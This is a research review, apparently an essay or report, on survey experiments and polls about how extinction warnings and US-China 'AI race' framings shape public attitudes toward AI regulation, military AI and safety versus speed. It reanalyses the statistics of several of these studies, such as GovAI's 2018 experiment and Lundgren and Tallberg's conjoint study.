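No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond to being told that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim itself, using extinction headlines. Rethink Priorities suggested a related experiment that would test replies to the objection that other priorities matter more.

Calling extinction talk a distraction might increase support for rules on present harms, as advocates of this claim presumably hope. It might instead only make people dismiss extinction risk, or make them suspicious of everyone who warns about AI, including those advocates. An experiment could distinguish these outcomes by giving one group an article about biased software and another group the same article plus a paragraph making the claim, then measuring concern about both risks and support for specific laws.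 If the extra paragraph lowered concern about extinction and changed nothing else, it would not have helped people harmed by biased software.

### Have newspapers, funders and lawmakers been distracted?

Existential risk takes up a small part of news coverage about AI's dangers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used an AI model to identify harms reported in English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm. Of these articles, 50.6% covered societal risks and 7.24% covered existential risks. Legal risks, harmful content and risks to people's thinking also got more coverage than existential risks did.

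*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, sorted articles from six countries into different categories and found that socioeconomic and environmental risks got the most coverage. The two studies cover the same period and draw on the same news database, so neither independently confirms the other. Both also omit many paywalled articles. Even so, only a very large error could turn 7% into a majority.

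If only a small share of AI coverage is about extinction, it's hard to argue that extinction has taken over the news, but we still don't know what editors would have published otherwise. A falling share for present harms wouldn't prove that extinction had displaced them, either. Suppose newspapers run 200 articles a month on AI risks, 100 of them about bias. After a famous scientist warns of extinction, they run 500 a month, 150 of them about bias. The share about bias has fallen from 50% to 30%, but newspapers are running 50 more articles about it each month.

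*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek et al., 2026) analysed 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, published in the year before the generative AI boom, and found more emphasis on current effects than on speculative futures. This gives a rough baseline but can't show what happened after extinction warnings became common. A better test would count articles about present harms before and after a sudden burst of extinction news, such as the one in May 2023, and compare newspapers that covered it heavily with those that barely mentioned it.

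Evidence on funding and lawmaking consists mostly of examples. Swoboda and colleagues point out that AI ethics organisations continued to receive money, and that public interest in AI ethics grew or held steady. But interest in AI as a whole was rising fast at the time, so interest in AI ethics might have grown more without competition from talk of extinction. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one focused on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

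These cases are evidence against the idea that politicians stopped caring about present harms. But we can't tell from them whether the politicians would have done more about those harms if nobody had talked about extinction. And Newsom vetoed the bill only after legislators had spent time on it.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls the distraction claim contested and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that governance agendas can make present harms less visible. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit is probably the best example for critics, since Swoboda and colleagues accept that it emphasized existential risk. They reply that an international meeting naturally deals with global dangers, just as climate summits deal with warming rather than local air pollution. That is a reasonable defence of the agenda, but time spent on extinction still left delegates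 less time to discuss present harms such as biased software.

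## Does being told of a race with China make people want to build faster?

Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The remark appears in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical article about how the race framing spread among policymakers. Researchers have tested the framing's effect on the public much less than they have tested the effect of extinction warnings. In the most direct experiment on Americans, from 2018, adding an argument for beating China changed very little. Other studies suggest that reminders of a rival can make people more willing to accept AI weapons or give up personal data, but none asked whether people wanted AI built faster.

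### An argument for winning the arms race

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults between June 6 and 14, 2018. They did the work for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford. The polling firm YouGov matched the participants to the adult population on gender, age, race and education. The researchers preregistered their analysis, and the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, a foundation, funded the work. Baobao Zhang later worked with Menon on the experiment about forecasts with different dates.

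All participants first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning, and that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. The control group read nothing else, while the other three groups each read one more short text.

In the nationalist text, military and technology leaders argued that the government should spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project. The text on the danger of war warned that both countries might rush to use military AI that they didn't fully understand or couldn't control, and it quoted Elon Musk calling competition over AI the most likely cause of a third world war. The common-humanity text repeated this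 warning word for word but quoted Stephen Hawking instead of Musk. Hawking said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization but could also do good if people managed it properly.

Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant giving up some advantages. The table adds up the weighted answers in GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*. The remaining participants were neutral or didn't know.

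| Text | People | Invest more in military AI: agree | Disagree | Cooperate with China: agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 510 | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% | 18.5% |
| Danger of war | 493 | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% | 15.7% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% | 15.2% |

The nationalist text did not raise support for investment. Its readers agreed slightly less than the control group with the statements on investment and cooperation, but both differences could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from these answers, which ignores the extra uncertainty from weighting, puts the text's effect on support for investment between −0.21 and +0.06 on a scale from −2 to 2, so a rise large enough to matter in practice is unlikely. The range for cooperation is −0.23 to +0.04, so the text may have somewhat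 reduced support for it.

Only the text on the danger of war had a statistically significant effect. It lowered support for investing in military AI but did not significantly raise support for cooperation.

### What the "27%" refers to

The text on the danger of war lowered the share of people who agreed with military investment by only 3.3 percentage points, from 49.4% to 46.1%, and raised the share who disagreed by about 6 points. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter that describes the experiment, reports that the text reduced agreement "by 27%", which could be misread to mean that a quarter of the public changed its mind.

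The published answers show where the figure comes from. The researchers scored "strongly agree" as 2, "somewhat agree" as 1, and so on down to −2. GovAI's *Methodology* explains that they gave people who answered "don't know" the average score of the whole sample, which is about 0.55 for this statement. The average scores are then:

Control group: 2 × 0.2338 + 0.2599 − 0.0888 − 2 × 0.0493 + 0.1334 × 0.55 ≈ 0.613

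Danger of war: 2 × 0.1826 + 0.2785 − 0.1287 − 2 × 0.0688 + 0.1245 × 0.55 ≈ 0.446

The difference is 0.167 points, which is 27% of 0.613. The 27% is therefore a relative fall in an average score, not a share of people or a fall of 0.27 points. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If the researchers had numbered the same five answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or less than 5%. The 0.17-point drop is about 4% of the distance between the two ends of the scale, so the wording in the report's own summary, that the message "slightly decreases" support, is fair.

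Even this small effect is uncertain. By the same rough method, its margin of error is about 0.14 points and its P value about 0.015. The experiment compared three texts with the control group on two statements, and the strictest correction for six tests would raise the P value to about 0.09.

The common-humanity text gives another reason for doubt, because its readers saw the same description of a race that runs out of control but supported investment almost exactly as much as the control group did. Perhaps the threat of a third world war mattered, or Musk being its source, or Hawking's hopeful ending cancelled the effect of the warning. But chance could produce much the same results. Zhang and Dafoe's experiment is at best weak evidence that describing the dangers of a race makes people want to race less hard.

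### A control group that had already heard of the race

The experiment's biggest limitation is that every group, including the control group, had just read that an arms race was beginning. The comparison therefore shows the effect of an extra argument on people who already know of a race, but not the effect of the news itself.

This experiment could have missed a large effect of the race framing. Suppose 40% of Americans would support more military AI if nobody mentioned China, one sentence about an arms race raises this to 49%, and an argument for winning adds nothing further. The experiment would then have measured an effect of zero, even though the race framing raised support by 9 points. These numbers are invented, but the data don't rule them out.

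The wording of the statements made this worse. The statement on investment itself included the reason to invest, that the United States must not fall behind China, so people in the control group who read the opening sentence and then this statement had read most of the nationalist argument.

Many participants may also have already believed that China might win the race, in which case they would have learned little from a memo warning of it. In a separate part of the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked half the participants to rate American AI research against that of other industrialized countries and the other half to rate China's. About 46% rated American research above average or the best in the world, and 53% rated Chinese research that highly.

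This problem is larger now than in 2018. President Trump has declared that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In a June 2026 survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called it important for the United States to lead in AI (Pew Research Center, 2026).

### What will people give up for the sake of the contest?

An experiment in China comes closer to testing the effect of reminding people of the rivalry. Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025), in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, randomly assigned some Chinese internet users to be reminded of the competition with the United States over AI, and others to be reminded of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. They then asked participants how willing they were to share personal data with private companies, the central government and local government.

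Both kinds of reminder are about what the researchers call "decoupling", the separation of the two countries' technology industries, and they made people more willing to share data with private companies. The abstract's last sentence also includes sharing with the government, but its main statement of the findings mentions only companies, so the effect on companies is safer to rely on.

Lee and colleagues think nationalism is the likely reason, because the increase was larger among men and people with a college education. This evidence is indirect, since those groups differ from others in many ways besides nationalism. The reminders also made people more likely to see data as a key input for Chinese companies competing in AI. Learning that data is useful could therefore have led people to share more of it, either on its own or together with nationalism.

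This result matters for the race framing because people accepted a personal sacrifice, but it doesn't show that Americans would do the same. Chinese participants were hearing about sanctions that a foreign government had imposed on their own country's firms, so they may have been responding to a grievance as much as to a race. People who are willing to share data with a company also may not want it to face fewer safety rules.

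*Public Opinion and National Security*, Singer's (2024) Oxford doctoral thesis, reports a related finding that people become more willing to bear economic costs when an adversary competes with their country over technology. The thesis uses survey experiments and natural experiments, in which an outside event takes the place of random assignment. Its cases include Britain's position between the United States and China and the threats to Taiwan's semiconductor industry. These studies varied security and trade rather than the pace of AI. Accepting economic costs to keep a technology from a rival could even mean selling less of it, which could slow the growth of the companies that make it.

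In the United States, *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) examined a different sacrifice, civil liberties. YouGov interviewed 3,281 adults between October 16 and 20, 2023. All of them read a warning, which did not mention AI, that the risk of conflict with China was higher than at any time since the end of the Cold War, and that China was spying on Americans and could disrupt their power grid. Bin Oslan varied only whether the warning was attributed to a non-partisan, Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning think tank.

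Participants then answered six questions on seven-point scales, for example about banning social media platforms, inspecting what people post, and letting the president ignore the Supreme Court in matters of national security. The source of the warning made no significant difference to the average answer on any question. Bin Oslan had expected people to give up more when the warning came from their own side, but the results did not support this. Three of the 12 tests of this prediction were significant at the 0.05 level, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for 12 tests, and they were not consistently in the predicted direction.

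The experiment can't show whether a Chinese threat makes Americans more willing to give up their liberties, because everyone in it read about the threat. Zhang and Dafoe's experiment has the same limitation. On the seven-point scale, people who saw the non-partisan version scored 4.73 on inspecting social media and 3.32 on letting the president ignore the Court, but without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the warning raised those scores.

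### Do people accept AI weapons because a rival has them?

A rival's progress matters most obviously with weapons, because a country that lacks a weapon may have to face it. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) describes an experiment in which some participants read that autonomous weapons would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives, while others were given no reason to want them. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, so the effects may be larger or smaller among the American public as a whole.

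He has said that a rival's behaviour works in the same way. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a report of a talk in the student newspaper the Colgate Maroon-News, quotes him as saying that people's moral qualms "go away" if adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology. The report gives no figures, and a remark in a talk is a loose summary, so the qualms may have weakened a good deal without disappearing.

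Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst whose 2013 survey had found a majority against autonomous weapons, criticised the experiment in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She points out that 48% of Horowitz's participants opposed the weapons and 38% supported them when given no added reason. He then gave people only considerations that favoured the weapons and never asked them to imagine robots that malfunctioned or killed civilians. She argues that leading questions will nearly always move people in the direction they lead.

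Horowitz replied that this was deliberate. Carpenter had already shown that most people opposed the weapons, so Horowitz wanted to know how firm their opposition was. If arguments for the weapons had failed to change anyone's mind, that would have been strong evidence that it was firm. He agrees that other studies should test the arguments against them. An experiment that tells people only that a rival is ahead has the same limit as one that shows only an extinction warning. Zhang and Dafoe's design was fairer in this respect because it also tested a message about the dangers of racing.

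In a 2018 poll by Brookings, a Washington think tank, 30% of respondents said AI technologies should be developed for warfare and 39% said they should not. When the question specified that adversaries were already developing such weapons, 45% said yes and 25% said no. The share who were unsure barely changed. But this compares two questions in a poll, not randomly assigned groups. C4ISRNET's *How Americans feel about the robots of war* (2018) adds that the sample, 2,000 adult internet users surveyed through Google over three days, was older and more male than the general public.

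A newer poll suggests that mentioning enemies can also make almost no difference. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons and another 49% wanted it to research them without deploying them, so 70% supported at least doing the research. When a further question gave the reason that enemies might use such weapons against Americans, 71% agreed that the country should research and develop them. Most people may already have had enemies in mind. The answers also show much more support for researching these weapons than for deploying them.

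*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. People with hawkish views on foreign policy were more supportive of military AI. To the researchers' surprise, so were people who saw greater risks in AI. The researchers suggest that some of these people regard military AI as a dangerous necessity. This is a correlation from a survey that showed nobody a race message, and other explanations are possible. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people who fear AI will oppose an arms race.

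### Does rivalry make people favour their own country's AI?

The race framing could make people dislike the rival's AI and want more AI from their own country. Experiments on technological nationalism, the idea that a nation's standing depends on its technology, have so far found more dislike of the rival's AI than desire for more domestic AI.

*One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, a study presented at the University of Hong Kong, combines an analysis of social media with two experiments. A preregistered survey experiment varied nationalism through messages about a threat to the nation's technology, which made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system. The other experiment varied the AI's origin by describing an identical model as the work of the participants' own nation, a rival power or an international open-source community. The results of the whole study indicate that people judge AI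 partly by its nationality. But the study measured feelings and evaluations, and a person can resent a foreign chatbot without wanting the government to help domestic firms overtake it.

Yujin Zhang of Columbia University and Gary Ziwen Zu of UC San Diego ran a pilot with 199 Americans ahead of a planned study of 2,200 people in each of the United States and China. They report it in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a poster for a 2025 conference. Participants read about a technology, either AI or electric vehicles, and said whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. The researchers varied how advanced the technology was and whether its owner was domestic, a friendly country or a competitor.

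In the pilot, the average answer for domestic technology was 3.5, whether the technology was ordinary or among the most advanced. For a competitor's technology, it was 2.9 if ordinary and 2.6 if advanced. People were warier of a rival's technology when it was advanced, but no keener on their own country's. If the full study found the same pattern, it would count against the view that rivalry makes people want the most advanced technology.

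The result may well not hold up, because only 199 people were spread over so many versions. The poster's table of averages also conflicts with its regression. The table shows more support for technology from friendly countries than from competitors, as the researchers predicted, but the regression gives the effect of a friendly owner as negative. One of the two probably has a sign or a label reversed. And because Zhang and Zu varied who owned the technology, nobody who read about domestic technology was told of a race.

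### Speed, security or cooperation?

Searches turned up no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that randomly assigned people to read an AI race message and then measured their support for regulation, a pause or cooperation with China. Campaigns may have run such tests privately. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a related experiment on whether people prefer rules that put safety before innovation, and whether they prefer international rules to national ones. However, it varied the features of the regulation, not what people were told about a rival.

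There is no direct evidence on whether being told of a race makes people want AI built faster. Zhang and Dafoe asked about military investment, and a person may want more military spending on AI while wanting companies to release their products more slowly. These experiments also don't test whether people who believe there is a race go on to accept Senator Cruz's further claim that regulation would make the US lose it, which a company opposed to regulation needs them to accept.

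The evidence that rivalry raises support for security measures is stronger. Horowitz's experiment, his remarks about adversaries and the Brookings poll all link rivalry to more support for weapons, and the Chinese experiment suggests a broader willingness to make sacrifices. But much of this evidence is old, and the part about rivals' weapons comes from a poll and a newspaper report.

Support for military investment doesn't seem to come at the expense of support for cooperation. In the 2018 experiment, about half of Americans favoured each, and the correlation between the answers was only −0.05, where −1 would mean that everyone who favoured one opposed the other. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* gives −0.03 for readers of the nationalist text and −0.12 for readers of the text on the danger of war, so even that warning hardly made people see a choice between the two policies. The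 report also says that 29% of those who favoured cooperation favoured military investment as well. This is hard to reconcile with a correlation near zero, which would put the figure at around half. The 29% may be the share of all participants who agreed with both.

Wanting both can be consistent, since a government can build up its forces while it negotiates, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. But many participants may not have considered that more spending on one side could make an agreement harder to reach, and Zhang and Dafoe propose testing opinion pieces or videos that explain this. Participants also weren't very hopeful about an agreement. Across five AI problems, their average estimate of the chance that the two countries could cooperate ranged from 40% to 48%.

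To settle whether hearing about a race makes people want to build AI faster, an experiment would need a group that reads nothing about a rival, and questions about safety testing, release dates and a treaty that don't mention falling behind. It would also need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in an evenly divided public. Zhang and Dafoe had about 500 per group, enough for the same chance of detecting a change of about 9 points.

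## What do people choose when safety is set against beating China?

Many polls ask how much beating China matters and what people would give up for it. Their results seem to conflict, in large part because the questions differ. Most Americans call leadership in AI important, but most also choose caution when they have to pick between caution and speed.

### How important is it to lead?

In spring 2025, the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, on a scale from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest") (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). Of those who answered, 72% chose 6 or more and 37% chose 10. RAND asks whether the public shares the White House's view that AI is a contest the country must win, and calls the answer "a resounding yes".

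The public looks less keen on leading in AI in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. Forty-three percent said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the United States to lead, 34% said "somewhat" important, and 22% said not too or not at all important.

The gap between 72% and 43% depends largely on which answers each organisation counted. RAND counted everyone above the midpoint of its scale. If it had counted only answers of 8 or more, its published figures would give about 57%. If Pew had included "somewhat important", it would have reported 77%. The surveys were also more than a year apart, so opinion may have changed, but a change in opinion isn't needed to explain the gap.

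Neither question mentioned anything people would have to give up for leadership, so RAND's data show that people value it but not that they would put it ahead of other aims. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that asked about several aims. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, which is close to Pew's figure. People could rate every aim highly, but many still rated competing with China below human control.

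### What happens when people must choose?

In December 2025, Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters what the top priority of American AI policy should be. Given two answers, 80% chose "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" and 19% chose "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations". In Fox's own report on the poll, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) says that majorities across the board favoured careful development.

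The sample was better than most, since the pollsters drew names at random from a national voter file. The results are harder to interpret, because each answer combined a pace of development with a reason for it. No answer fitted someone who wanted rapid development to find new medicines, or careful development to keep dangerous tools away from China. The question also didn't say that careful development would cost the United States its lead, so a voter could choose it and still expect the country to stay ahead.

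Fox got the same 80% to 19% split in May 2026, when it asked whether regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest or promoting innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes that question without mentioning a rival country. The words about China in the December question may have had little effect, although the two questions also differed in other ways.

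Another polling firm, Change Research, asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 to weigh stricter AI rules against the risk of falling behind China. According to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority preferred stricter rules "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". Swartz, who works for the firm, paraphrases the question and gives no percentages, so the size of the majority is unclear.

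The margin was much smaller in a March 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters for Napolitan News Service (2026). Asked which was the bigger risk, 43% chose "limited government regulation" of companies developing AI, and 33% chose strict regulations that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Another 23% weren't sure, an answer almost nobody gave in the Fox poll. This explains only part of the difference, because without the unsure group the Napolitan result would be about 57% to 43%, compared with 80% to 19% in the Fox poll.

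*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll that found an even closer split. In September 2026, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were divided on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk.

Caution tends to win by a smaller margin when pollsters mention its possible downsides. These polls differ in their samples, dates and wording, though, so the pattern doesn't prove that mentioning the downsides narrowed the margin. America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, came somewhat closer to testing this by asking the same people twice. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader, 50% preferred limits and 33% preferred developing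 AI as quickly as possible.

That is a large shift for a single argument, but the poll had no control group. The organisation was also looking for usable arguments, since it advises readers that the Chinese threat can "soften support for restrictions". More people still wanted limits than speed.

### Which features of a policy do people care about?

When each answer in a poll combines several considerations, the poll can't show which of them people were responding to, but a conjoint experiment can. Researchers describe two policies as short lists of features, set each feature at random, and ask people to choose between the policies. Over many pairs, policies with a given feature and policies without it have the same other features on average, so if people choose the ones with it more often, that feature is the reason.

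Magnus Lundgren of the University of Gothenburg and Jonas Tallberg of Stockholm University ran such an experiment in December 2025, with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They published the results in July 2026 as *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Each participant judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal was meant to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply nationally or internationally.

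People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was safety, which means that they chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals. These figures understate the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose and the choice revealed nothing about it. In such pairs, half the proposals win whatever people think. For the other 57% of pairs, the share choosing safety works out at roughly:

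(0.56 − 0.43 × 0.50) / 0.57 ≈ 0.61

When one proposal was for safety and the other for innovation, people chose safety about 61% of the time. This preference is clear but weaker than in the Fox polls. The proposals often differed in other ways too, and those differences could outweigh a proposal's purpose. About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them made the preferences only slightly stronger.

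The other features mattered much less. Governments were preferred to technology firms by about 3 points, and international rules to national ones by about the same margin. The preference for international rules did not appear in the two countries that lead in AI, as Chinese participants preferred national rules and Americans showed no clear preference. The American result matches the May 2026 Fox poll, in which 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently.

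The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China it was not statistically significant (P = 0.072), although it became significant when the researchers dropped the weights that made the sample resemble the population. In an exploratory analysis, the advantage of safety was 8.5 points smaller among people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. Policymakers tend to come from the first group, so they may hear less demand for safety from the people around them than there is in the country as a whole.

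Lundgren and Tallberg preregistered their main hypotheses and gave balanced descriptions of AI's benefits and risks before each set of proposals. Their experiment is therefore the best evidence that people put safety ahead of innovation when they compare policies. It is weaker evidence about how people weigh safety against winning the race, because no proposal included a rival getting ahead as a consequence of choosing safety.

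### How much does the alternative matter?

People's answers to a forced choice also depend on the alternative offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives examples from an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. The institute asked about the same or nearly the same ban twice, each time with a different alternative. The remaining respondents were unsure.

| Ban | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
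|---|---|---|---|
| New data centers in your community | Data centers with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| New data centers in your community | Data centers with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |
| AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe | Guardrails | 21% | 66% |

Support for banning local data centers fell by 19 points when the alternative included guardrails, which could mean safety requirements, transparency rules and help for displaced workers. Support for banning more powerful AI fell by 42 points, from 63% of voters to 21%. Voters may not have changed their minds, because a person who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no rules least will choose the ban when the alternative is no rules and reject it when the alternative includes guardrails. A campaigner for the ban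 could truthfully cite the 63% figure, and an opponent the 21%.

The institute also asked eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest for government testing focused on national security, in a question that cited critics who said testing could "slow down American AI development". It was highest for guardrails against bioweapons and loss of control, when the alternative was no regulation. That question gave no argument against guardrails, although the institute says it generally paired each option with its strongest objection. The eight questions also covered different policies, so the 19-point range isn't due to wording alone.

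The institute isn't neutral. TIME describes it as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. It reports that YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023. That is some reassurance about the institute's online panel, but not about how it words its questions. For example, before choosing between guardrails and no regulation, people had to say whether they agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should address it.

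This was also not a proper experiment on wording, because most people apparently answered one version after another. The institute says it used split samples, in which different people see different versions, for several topics. But AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the full list of questions, marks those that only some people received, and none of the eight is marked. People who saw several versions may have tried to keep their answers consistent. If so, the range could have been wider if each person had seen only one version.

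### Do people reject the race or its price?

The same survey contains the best evidence that people accept the goal of staying ahead. When asked which of two aims of AI policy mattered more, 71% of voters chose "maintaining America's strategic advantage" and keeping powerful AI from the country's enemies, while 17% chose giving developers "the freedom to innovate". Yet in another question, 69% wanted the government to focus on reviewing advanced models for serious risks, and only 19% wanted it to avoid new requirements and help American companies develop AI quickly. If everyone answered both questions, as the list indicates, at least 40% of voters (71 + 69 − 100) chose both strategic advantage and safety review.

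In March 2025, Change Research found that a majority of 2,299 registered voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, and a majority also wanted stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive. Many people in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment likewise backed both military investment and cooperation with China.

People may also see caution as a way to compete. In a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. But the careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A voter who feared China could easily have chosen it for that reason.

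Most Americans therefore seem to accept the goal of beating China but reject the weaker regulation that advocates of the race framing attach to it. RAND is right that the public cares about leading, but mistaken if it takes this as support for whatever winning might require.

It is less clear that people would accept falling behind. The questions that mention this outcome describe it only as something that "might" or could "potentially" happen, and some respondents may not have believed it. They would then be rejecting Senator Cruz's claim that regulation loses the race, rather than believing it and choosing safety anyway. Others may think the United States is not ahead. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, while 12% thought the United States was.

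A conjoint experiment could separate these possibilities by specifying where each policy would leave the United States relative to China. Some policies would leave it two years ahead, others level or two years behind, and the strictness of the safety rules would vary independently. The results would show how large a lead people would give up for stricter rules, and whether they would still choose those rules if the loss were certain.

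## Do these framings divide people by party?

No published experiment appears to show that an extinction-risk appeal or a race framing widens the gap between Democrats and Republicans. But most of the experiments were too small to detect such an effect unless it was very large. Polls show that Democrats have replaced Republicans as the party more worried about AI since about 2023, as Republicans have grown less worried and Democrats more so. This shift could have happened without either message.

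The same doubt applies to Republicans' greater enthusiasm for American leadership in AI. The race framing may have persuaded more of them, or they may simply agree with a president who uses it. They may also have cared more about national strength before AI became an issue.

### Why party differences are hard to detect

To find out whether a message divides people, researchers compare its effect on Democrats with its effect on Republicans. Each effect is already a difference between two groups, so the comparison contains the chance error of four. Take again the invented experiment on regulation, with 300 Democrats and 300 Republicans in each group. With opinion evenly split on a yes-or-no question, the standard errors are:

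One group's share: √(0.50 × 0.50 / 300) ≈ 2.9 points

The effect within one party: √(2.9² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.1 points

The difference between the two parties' effects: √(4.1² + 4.1²) ≈ 5.8 points

The margin of error for that last figure is 1.96 × 5.8, or about 11 points. A true difference of 11 points would reach significance only about half the time. The difference would have to be about 16 points to have an 80% chance of being detected, and most of these messages have smaller effects than that on any group.

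Many of the AI experiments were about this size or smaller. Menon and Zhang had roughly 610 people for each forecast about jobs, or at most about 305 per party if the parties were equal in size. Roniger had about 300 people per article, which gives a margin of about 16 points. Even Hoes and Gilardi's largest study, with about 1,200 people per group, would have a margin of about 8 points on a yes-or-no question.

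A study would need about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between a framing's effects on members of the two parties, four times as many as it would need for a 5-point overall effect.

### Would voters punish a candidate over AI?

The Institute for Family Studies included a survey experiment on candidates in its January 2026 survey of almost 6,200 Americans. Besides a national sample, it interviewed extra people in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Each participant considered either a Democratic or a Republican candidate for their district who held one of three positions:

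- AI companies should be legally liable for harms to children.
- The law should limit states' power to regulate AI, a policy known as preemption.
- Power plants for AI data centers should get faster permits.

The institute assigned the candidate's party and position at random, then asked people whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. Preemption and faster permits divided the parties more. Democrats strongly opposed candidates who backed either one, while Republicans nationally were fairly neutral. But in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republicans reacted very negatively to Republican candidates who supported preemption, while in the states where he did worst, they favored such candidates.

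The contrast between states is the least certain of these results. The institute grouped the states this way after noticing that Republicans in its six chosen states differed from those elsewhere. Three positions, two candidate parties, two kinds of voter and three kinds of state make 36 groups, averaging about 170 people each. Some large differences between groups this small will appear by chance.

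People are also poor judges of how their votes would change, and the institute advises taking these answers "with a grain of salt". A loyal Republican may say "more likely" just to express approval of a policy. Every participant read about some position on AI, so the experiment can compare positions with one another but can't show how a candidate who said nothing about AI would do.

The institute has repeatedly warned against preemption, and its summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, calls accelerationism "a political loser for Republicans". The institute says it tried to word the questions neutrally, and some participants complained that the survey favored the AI industry. Random assignment keeps the institute's preferences from biasing the comparison between positions, but those preferences could still have influenced which positions it tested. Liability for harming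 children is about as sympathetic as any regulation a candidate could propose.

The same survey tested five public figures' statements about AI without naming the speakers:

| Speaker, not shown to participants | Main point of the statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and enriches an elite | 44% |
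| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | The US must help its companies win and cut red tape | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, an AI investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

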